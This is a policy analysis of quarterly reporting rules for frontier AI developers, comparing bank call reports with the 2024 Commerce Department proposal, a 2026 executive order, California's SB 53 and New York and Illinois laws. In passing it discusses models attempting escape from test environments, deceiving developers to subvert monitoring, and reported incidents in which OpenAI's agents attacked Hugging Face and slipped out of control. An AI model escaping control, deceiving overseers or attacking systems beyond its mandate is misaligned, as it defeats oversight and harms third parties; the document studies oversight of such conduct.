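The comparison is somewhat unfair to examiners. They designed the rating to summarize a bank's condition, and part of their job is to rescue the banks they rate worst. Each rescue counts as a false alarm in this kind of test. The data also come from a period when some banks went years without an examination, a practice Congress ended in 1991. The result is still relevant to the recent move to longer examination cycles. If a rating is useful for about six months, a bank examined every 18 months has an outdated rating two-thirds of the time.

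Examinations also improve the filings. When examiners decide that a bank has understated its bad loans, they make it set aside money or record the loss, and the correction appears in the next call report. Cole and Gunther think the formula did almost as well as fresh ratings because it used figures that examiners had just corrected. They cite research by Allen Berger and Sally Davies, who found in 1994 that examination results reach the public through call reports.

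Their own figures complicate this explanation, because the formula did best on the banks that had gone longest without a new rating, where examiners had made no recent corrections. Banks close to failure may no longer be able to hide their losses, or banks may report accurately enough because they expect an eventual visit. Neither possibility suggests that the filings would stay accurate if banks stopped expecting examiners at all.

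### Choosing figures for AI companies

The core deposit ratio failed at SVB because it counted deposits by type of account, but the danger came from the size of the balances. A filing for AI developers could easily repeat the mistake, for example by covering only models on public sale and leaving out internal ones that can alter the company's code. Total compute is a more useful measure, but two companies with the same total could be running very different risks if one let its models work unsupervised.

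SVB's history also suggests deciding in advance how regulators will respond to a bad figure. For example, a law could require an examination within 30 days if the rate of escape attempts doubled between two filings. US banking law already has automatic triggers, known as prompt corrective action, that restrict a bank when its capital falls below set levels. SVB did not set them off because its capital ratio was above average. A trigger can stop officials from waiting for more evidence, but only if it is tied to the right figure.

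Known reporting dates would encourage AI developers to window-dress their reports, as they encourage banks to. Figures that cover the whole quarter are again the best defense. A developer could pause some of its unsupervised AI agents on June 30, but that would hardly change the total hours they had worked since April 1. Test results need more care, since a company could put off an unflattering test until after the deadline unless it also had to report which tests it had postponed.

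### Too few companies, and no common unit

Much of the call report's predictive value comes from data on thousands of past failures. Cole and Gunther estimate that a formula like theirs needs data on 50 to 100 failures. Only 11 banks failed in 1994, and by then they doubted that the lessons of the 1980s would still hold. About 2.5% of the banks in their sample failed within two years. If ten frontier developers failed at the same rate, 50 failures would take about 400 years.

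It is also unclear what would count as a failure at a frontier AI developer. Correia and colleagues could date most bank failures from the day an official appointed a receiver or closed the bank, but a developer could lose control of a model and remain a profitable company. The worst outcomes people worry about are too harmful for any regulator to wait until it had observed 50 of them.

Banks also report in dollars, which makes very different risks comparable. A $15 billion loss on bonds and a $15 billion loss on loans reduce equity by the same amount, so an official can add them and subtract the total from the bank's equity. There is no agreed way to add up 10^26 training operations, a 1.5% rate of escape attempts and a high score on a test of hacking skill, and no equivalent of equity for measuring how much risk an AI company can bear.

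An AI regulator would therefore have to start with simpler comparisons, between quarters or between developers, and set its warning levels by judgment. Bank supervisors do something similar when a new danger appears, because they can add a screen for it immediately but can't fit a statistical model until banks have failed.

Minor incidents might eventually provide some of the missing data. AI companies already record tens of thousands of them, enough to test whether any line in a filing predicts a rise in incidents the next quarter. But minor incidents may have different causes from severe ones. A formula based on small escapes from test environments could miss a dangerous model that behaved well in every test, just as one based on bad loans would probably have missed SVB.

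## The 2023 executive order and the Commerce Department's quarterly proposal

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring AI developers to report to it four times a year. The rule never took effect, but it is the closest the US government has come to a call report for AI. The proposal stemmed from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023.

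### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models." The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The definition included models with safeguards against such uses.

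These companies had to keep the government informed about their training plans, who held their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to expose a model's flaws. Until official testing guidance came out, they had to include any results on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run these tests.

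The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The order set thresholds for the department to use until it chose its own. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered any computing cluster in a single data center that had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform 10^20 operations per second.

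The administration set the model threshold above existing models but expected the next generation to pass it, according to a Time report cited in *The AI Executive Order*, a November 2023 analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used about 1/318 of the threshold amount of compute.

Section 4.2 also required the department to propose rules that would make US cloud companies report foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models. That part relied on a different emergency law.

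### From one survey to four filings a year

The department began by sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) summarizes a talk in which Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the survey would cover large training projects and safety testing.

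The answers are secret because the department sent the survey under the Defense Production Act, which bans publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. Outsiders therefore can't judge how good the answers were or what officials did with them.

A single survey soon goes out of date. On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that surveys defense-related industries, proposed a permanent requirement in the Federal Register (2024). It would have become section 702.7 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Either of two activities would trigger it:

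- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second

The rule applied to anyone located in the United States, and to US citizens, permanent residents and companies, including companies' foreign branches. If they did either of these things, or planned to within six months, they had to notify the Bureau by email. Notifications were due 15 days after the end of each quarter (April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15), compared with 30 days for bank call reports.

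The Bureau would then send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer. If a notification or an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days from the Bureau's notice to correct it, and another 14 if the correction was incomplete too. It had seven days to answer any clarifying questions, though it could ask for more time. The questions had to address four subjects, three of them carried over from the order:

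- training and development of dual-use foundation models, both under way and planned, and the security of the training process
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives
- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns

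The proposal required a company with nothing more to report to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. This is sensible because officials otherwise could not tell whether a silent company had stopped training large models or was failing to report.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The range included zero because the model threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use." The Bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, nearly the same as the official estimate for the longest call report. The Bureau did not explain how it arrived at the 5,000-hour estimate, and it had not yet published the questions companies would have to answer.

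### One training run under the rule

Suppose a developer decides in March to train a model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, as in the earlier example on counting compute. It will use about 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak, the chips together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. The developer plans to start on July 1.

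The run is above the threshold. The cluster is not, because its 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each make exactly 10^20. The rule applied only to clusters above that, so one more chip would make it reportable.

If the Bureau takes ten days to send its questions and finds some faults in the answers, the year might go as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 15 | The developer emails the Bureau that it plans a run above 10^26 operations |
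| April 25 | The Bureau sends its questions |
| May 25 | Answers are due |
| June 1 | The Bureau finds the answers incomplete |
| June 15 | Corrected answers are due |
| June 20 | The Bureau asks a clarifying question |
| June 27 | The reply is due |
| July 1 | Training starts |
| July 15 | Second notification; the run is under way |
| August 5 | Training ends |
| October 15 | Third notification |

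The government would learn of the model 11 weeks before training started, even if the developer never meant to release it. The early answers could describe the developer's plans and security, but not test results, because the model would not exist yet.

Test results would take longer to reach the Bureau. If the Bureau again took ten days to send questions after the July notification, the answers would be due on August 24, 19 days after training ended and perhaps before the developer had finished testing. After the October notification, they would be due on November 24, when the model could have been writing the company's code for more than three months.

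It is also not entirely clear whether the October notification would have to mention the run. The Bureau's introduction to the rule says companies would report activities from the quarter just ended as well as plans for the next six months. But the operative text on notifications would require companies to identify only planned activities, although its definition of who must file includes companies already engaged in such activities.

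The look-ahead requirement works less well when plans change. If the developer decided on April 16 to start at once, the run would be over by May 21, and the first notification would not be due until July 15, eight weeks later. Large projects rarely start that suddenly, but Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer may know only weeks ahead that a run will pass the threshold. The rule also did not say how firm a plan had to be before a company must report it.

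The rule also left out much that a regulator would want to know. The first email only had to identify the planned activity. A developer that reported a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would not have to mention ten experiments of 0.9 × 10^26 operations each, although together they would use 7.5 times as much compute as the reported run. The developer also did not have to state its total compute or how it divided this between research and serving customers.

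The rule had no separate reporting item for incidents or internal use. If a model broke out of its test environment in August, the rule did not require the developer to report it at the time. Red-team results might have included something similar, since the rule's definition of red-teaming covers the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors." The Bureau could also have asked about incidents, or about the work that models did inside the company, under the fourth subject, but a company had no duty to raise these matters unless asked.

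### Questions without a form

Unlike the call report, with its fixed definitions, the proposed rule only named four subjects. The Bureau would write the questions later and send them to each company after that company had filed a notification. The rule also allowed the Bureau to ask about other subjects.

Two companies could therefore have received different questions, or answered the same question in different ways. One might have reported its red-team results on hacking as a success rate over 1,000 attempts, and the other as a paragraph of expert opinion. An official could have learned a lot from either answer but still not known which model was more dangerous. Comparing quarters would have been just as hard if the Bureau had changed the questions each time.

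The Bureau might have solved this by sending everyone the same questionnaire. It already had general approval from the White House budget office for its industrial surveys and planned to use that approval for the new survey. This would have let it change its questions much faster than bank agencies can change the call report. But companies and outside researchers would have had less chance to challenge a badly worded question, and officials could have dropped an important one without public notice.

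Even the two triggers were less exact than they look, though the rule settled two possible factor-of-two ambiguities. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it measured a cluster's speed "without sparsity," meaning without a shortcut that skips some calculations involving zeros. Morrison Foerster quotes a speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip, at which about 50,500 chips would reach the threshold. But that speed assumes sparsity. Without it, the chip is half as fast, so reaching the threshold would take about 101,000 chips.

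The rule did not specify how precise the numbers in the calculation had to be, and the same chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A company could have roughly halved its reported speed by using the 16-bit figure.

The order's threshold applied to all the compute used to train a model, while the rule's applied to a training run, which it defined as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power." Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 0.5 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 exceeds the order's threshold, but under the rule the developer could argue that these were two runs, each too small to report. Developers would have had more reason to use this loophole as reinforcement learning took a larger share of compute.

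The proposed rule covered clusters more broadly than the order in one respect, because it no longer required all the machines to be in a single data center. A developer could not have avoided reporting just by splitting its chips between two buildings joined by a fast link.

The Bureau asked for comments on how often companies should file, how it should collect and store their sensitive answers, and where to set the thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that compute thresholds could miss strong models and burden open-source projects.

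The first objection has held up well, because letting a model work longer on each answer can substitute for training compute. Morrison Foerster had already raised the related concern that companies might design models and clusters to stay just below the thresholds, as Nvidia had designed chips to stay just below export limits.

The second objection is weaker, since a few hundred hours of paperwork would add little to the work of a project that could afford 10^26 operations. But the questions were poorly suited to open models. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to download can't say much about who possesses them or how it protects them.

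### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defense. Its best-known power, in Title I, lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Biden's 2023 order used only Title VII, a milder power that lets the president gather information, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. The president can demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony where this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer the Act. The power explicitly extends to studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.

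Republicans objected within weeks. According to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent and concerning because he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for chip production. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) reports that industry lobbyists and conservative activists had joined the opposition by late January.

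At a House hearing in March 2024, Representative Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, defended the order by arguing that Congress was failing to act. "We're not doing anything," he said (The Washington Times, 2024). That is a good argument for a rule, but it does not answer the legal objection, because a president does not gain power when Congress fails to act.

Mehra (2025) sets out that objection in detail in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra accepts that the wording on reports is broad, but points out that the president can demand them only to administer the Act, whose purpose is to ensure the country has the goods it needs for defense. Earlier presidents had used the Act to get more of something, such as minerals, ventilators or vaccines, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra also argues that the order covered fraud, bias and the labeling of AI-generated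 content, which have little to do with defense, and that the reports looked like preparation for regulating the industry. Courts might therefore have applied the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to read broad wording as a grant of power over matters of great economic or political significance.

In the introduction to the proposed rule, the Bureau said it expected dual-use foundation models to improve military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software. It argued that the government therefore needed to know how many US companies could build them, in case it had to encourage more. The government needed test results because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the military relied on. It also had to prepare defense companies for enemies who used such models.

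This reasoning fits some of the questions better than others. Asking how many companies can train a frontier model, and where their clusters are, is close to what the Act describes as an industry study. Asking whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a biological weapon is further from it, because that has little to do with what US industry can produce. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said in its announcement that the rule would help in "safeguarding against potential abuses," which sounds more like a reason to regulate the industry than to study its supply.

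Mehra's case also has a gap, because the passages it quotes about bias and labeling are not in section 4.2, which mentions national defense and critical infrastructure. Mehra also thinks that courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. On that view, the Act could support at least part of a quarterly filing if each question were clearly connected to defense. Questions about weight security would probably pass this test, but a question about the share of a company's research done by AI agents would be harder to justify.

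In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein infers that Hegseth had in mind the Act's Title I powers, which are far stronger than those Biden's order relied on, and notes that the order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

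Whatever a court would have decided, the Defense Production Act is an unreliable basis for a permanent filing because Congress has to keep renewing it. The law behind the call report has no expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Congress extended the Act by only eight months, to September 30, 2026. Congress also let the Act lapse in 1990, just before the Gulf War.

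### What happened after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among 78 actions. Trump confirmed the revocation in a letter to the Speaker of the House that March.

Three days later, the White House issued a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that hindered US dominance in AI, or propose to do so.

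Neither order mentions the quarterly reporting rule. A proposed rule has no legal force, so the department could abandon it by not finalizing it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

The revocation removed only one of the three legal bases that the proposal cited. The others were the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order delegating the president's powers under it, so a later administration could revive the rule without new legislation as long as the Act is in force. The Bureau still conducts industrial surveys. According to Newsroom America, in November 2026 it was about to survey some 500 manufacturers about obstacles to industrial 3D printing.

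If the rule had been in force from April 2025, companies would have filed seven times by October 2026. The government would have had a list of very large training runs from the period when developers began to hold back their strongest models, but it would still have known little about what those models were doing inside the companies.

### The voluntary approach of 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing new models, along with classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models."

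A participating developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Some accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), describe this as 30 days before public release. The order's wording is more useful to the government because trusted partners may get a model well before the public does.

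Access to a model can reveal more than a questionnaire. Under the 2024 proposal, officials would have read the developer's account of its tests, while the new framework lets them run their own. The new framework also avoids the problem Omaar raised because it uses hacking ability instead of compute as the criterion, so it covers a model that is good at hacking even if training it took little compute.

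In other ways the 2026 order covers much less than the 2024 proposal. It is about cybersecurity, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Its 30-day period is tied to giving the model to someone else, so a model that stays inside the company may never be tested under the order. The 2024 proposal would have required the company to give notice of the same model before training began. The new order also produces no regular figures that officials could compare over time.

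Participation is also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticized the order for leaving the decision to companies. CIO Dive reports that two industry groups praised it for the same reason.

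The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It does not mention mandatory reporting, so a quarterly filing requirement could coexist with the order. The administration has also been willing to compel a company when it saw a threat. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

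In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill to make early access compulsory. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), companies would have to give the NSA access to each covered model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. They would not need approval to release the model. The bill would no longer let developers decline to provide access, but it too would apply only to models intended for the market.

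In Section 6 of Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the White House also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The order did not specify what companies would have to disclose or how often.

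## California's SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois

California already requires the largest frontier developers to send the state a summary of certain risk assessments every three months. The requirement is one sentence in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect in January 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add the same requirement to federal law. Laws similar to SB 53 take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027.

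### The duties around the filing

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by treating them as separate runs, as it might have under the Commerce Department's proposed rule.

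Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The act creates four kinds of document.

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
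| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state |

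The framework describes how the company handles ten subjects, including deciding whether a model is dangerous, protecting unreleased weights, and managing the risks of using models internally. The company writes the framework itself but must then follow it. It publishes the transparency report when it releases a model, and a model card counts as the report if it contains the required information.

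Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers may not misstate whether they are following their frameworks. The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, whereas a bank can be fined even for an honest mistake in a call report.

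Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, whereas a bank's penalty for a false call report grows each day. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so because its penalty section covers only large developers.

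### One sentence, read closely

SB 53's recurring duty is for developers to send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting ..." of frontier models. This wording leaves developers considerable discretion.

The word "any" makes it unclear what a developer must do if it has made no assessment. On the most natural reading, it doesn't have to submit anything, because there is nothing to summarize. Unlike the Commerce Department's proposal, the act does not require the developer to confirm that it has nothing to report, so officials can't tell whether a developer that submits nothing made no assessment or failed to report one.

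The framework partly fills this gap because it must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, and the company can be fined for not following it. But the company decides how often the framework requires an assessment.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, judges the risk of using it internally to be low, and sends a summary on March 31. In April it lets the model launch training runs without a person's approval, and by June the model is running for ten times as many hours. If the developer's framework requires a new assessment only for a new model, the developer has nothing to send on June 30, although the risk may have changed more in that quarter than in the previous one.

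"Catastrophic risk" narrows the duty further. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
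- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A company could measure the share of its research that its models now do and keep the result private, because this measurement is not an assessment of catastrophic risk.

The act does not define "summary," and the confidential summary need not name the model. Two sentences reporting that the company had assessed its models and found the risk acceptable might be enough. To challenge them, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that they were not a "compliant document," with no list of required contents to point to. The act is much more specific about the public transparency report, which must list the languages a model supports.

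The developer also largely controls the schedule. It can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, and the act does not give the office power to approve or reject the choice. A company that filed once a year could point out that the act requires only a yearly review of the framework. The attorney general could sue, arguing that a yearly schedule is unreasonable, but a court might take more than a year to decide.

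The act also leaves unclear what officials should do with the summaries. It requires the office to review developers' incident reports and lets it share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It has no such provisions for the summaries, and it restricts access to them to staff with a specific need to know. The office could comply by storing the summaries securely without reading them.

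The duty still has some value because it covers models that a company never releases, which few rules do, and because confidentiality may make companies more candid. Each summary is also a dated statement by the company. If a developer reported low risk in March and an internal model caused a disaster in May, the attorney general could compare the summary with what the company's staff knew at the time. But no officer has to sign the summary, and the act does not require the company to keep the assessment it summarizes.

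### When an incident becomes reportable

A developer must report a "critical safety incident," which SB 53 defines as any of four things.

| Event | What else the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury as a result |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | The risk must meet the act's definition, with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion |
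| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury as a result |
| A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No harm, but it must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only once someone has used them to hurt people, when a warning would be of little use. Even if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft alone would not be reportable. The act also does not define "loss of control," so two companies could disagree about whether a model that briefly left its test environment had been out of control.

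Deception is the only event on the list that a developer must report before anyone is harmed. Deception during tests is excluded, which is reasonable because a company that tries to provoke deception should not have to file a report each time it succeeds. But the state therefore gets no count of these results, and the developer decides whether an episode outside a test shows a materially higher risk.

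A September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly describes late amendments that limited some of these incidents to cases of actual harm. The act's whistleblower provisions keep a wider definition, under which a theft of weights counts if it results in property damage, but that definition only helps determine which employees the act protects.

Under SB 53, employees responsible for assessing or handling the risk of critical safety incidents can take concerns about a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general without retaliation. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, so a company's board receives employees' concerns more regularly than the state does.

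### The first year

Developers can submit incident reports and periodic summaries confidentially through a secure portal, which members of the public can also use to report incidents. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, leads to the portal. The page repeats the act's sentence on the summaries and adds no instructions.

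The office could improve the filings without a new law. It has to provide a way to submit summaries, and the act does not stop it from adding fields for the models covered, the date of each assessment and the method used. A developer could probably leave those fields blank without penalty, but most would find filling them in easier than explaining why they hadn't.

Outsiders have little way to judge how filing has gone. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed, but the act does not require the report to cover the summaries. Even disclosing how many companies filed, and on what schedules, would show whether the three-month interval had become the norm.

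Incidents in 2026 exposed some of the act's limits. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. The California Attorney General's office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

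In November, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Some allegations, such as misleading the public about safeguards, resemble what SB 53 prohibits, but the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its "internal policies," which may not be the same as its published framework.

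If the allegation is correct, the state obtained one of the most useful figures about a frontier developer through an investigation, after the law had been in force for most of a year. OpenAI could have fully complied by filing a summary every quarter without ever reporting that figure. A standard form that defined loss of control and required the figure would have produced it earlier. The figure would have covered only the episodes the company had noticed, and according to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face.

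Enforcement also depends on staff who can tell a good assessment from a bad one. Hirst and Hossain, in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*, report that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists." These staff would have more information to evaluate if the summaries had to cover a fixed set of items.

### What New York and Illinois add

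The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, included annual safety reviews and penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals that version and replaces it with one much closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final bill on March 27, 2026.

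New York's final law includes the recurring filing. Developers must file summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule "agreed upon with the regulator," according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. California lets the developer choose the alternative schedule, so the two requirements are not quite the same, although Cooley says they match. If New York's regulator must agree to the schedule, it can refuse a yearly one, which makes the duty considerably stronger than California's.

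The summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers and so has long experience with periodic reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the office can also make rules. This power may be New York's most important addition. If it extends to the summaries, the office could specify what they must contain and revise the list as the technology changes. California's Legislature would have to amend SB 53 to do the same.

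New York will also require a large developer to submit a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement must include the developer's identity and contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, information about its owners. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, these companies will also share the cost of administering the disclosure rules. SB 53 has no registration requirement, so California officials, unlike New York's, have to work out for themselves which companies owe them a summary.

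New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same basic contents for reports in both states, such as the date, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The shorter deadline helps only with events that meet the definition of a reportable incident, which excludes many lesser episodes.

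Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which start in 2028, address a weakness of the California and New York filings, in which the company assesses itself and then summarizes its own assessment.

An auditor can ask to see the work behind a summary, much as a bank examiner can open a loan file. But annual audits would be too infrequent to replace quarterly figures. A developer might train and retire an internal model between two audits, and the auditor would have to reconstruct what the model had done from records the company chose to keep.

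There must also be enough competent auditors, and two new California laws could help. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on both.

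### Too thin, or one state too many

Some critics think SB 53 demands too little. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying. According to the California State Assembly analysis, some late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the internal-use assessments confidential. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credits the act with holding companies to their own commitments but argues that transparency alone is not enough.

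Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) offer the best defense of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. In their view, SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

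Their argument is a good reason to let companies design their own safety practices for now, but not to leave the quarterly summary undefined. Evidence is of little use to later lawmakers if nobody can compare it. The Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in SB 53's findings, but the mandatory summary is not standardized, and its objectivity depends on the company.

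After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI joined those asking California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025, and quotes an expert who thought stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead over competitors.

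The concern about burdening smaller companies applies more to monitoring than to filing. OpenAI described its new safeguards as expensive and compute-intensive, so a smaller rival might struggle to afford them. A quarterly form would cost very little by comparison, and the $500 million revenue threshold already exempts most small companies from the summary.

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to draw up new safety plans after rejecting a tougher law (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published on November 18 and not yet law, call for state-set safety standards, independent testing during and after training, wider incident reporting, and power to order a dangerous model shut down. According to the Governor of California, they also include transparency about AI research done by AI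 systems.

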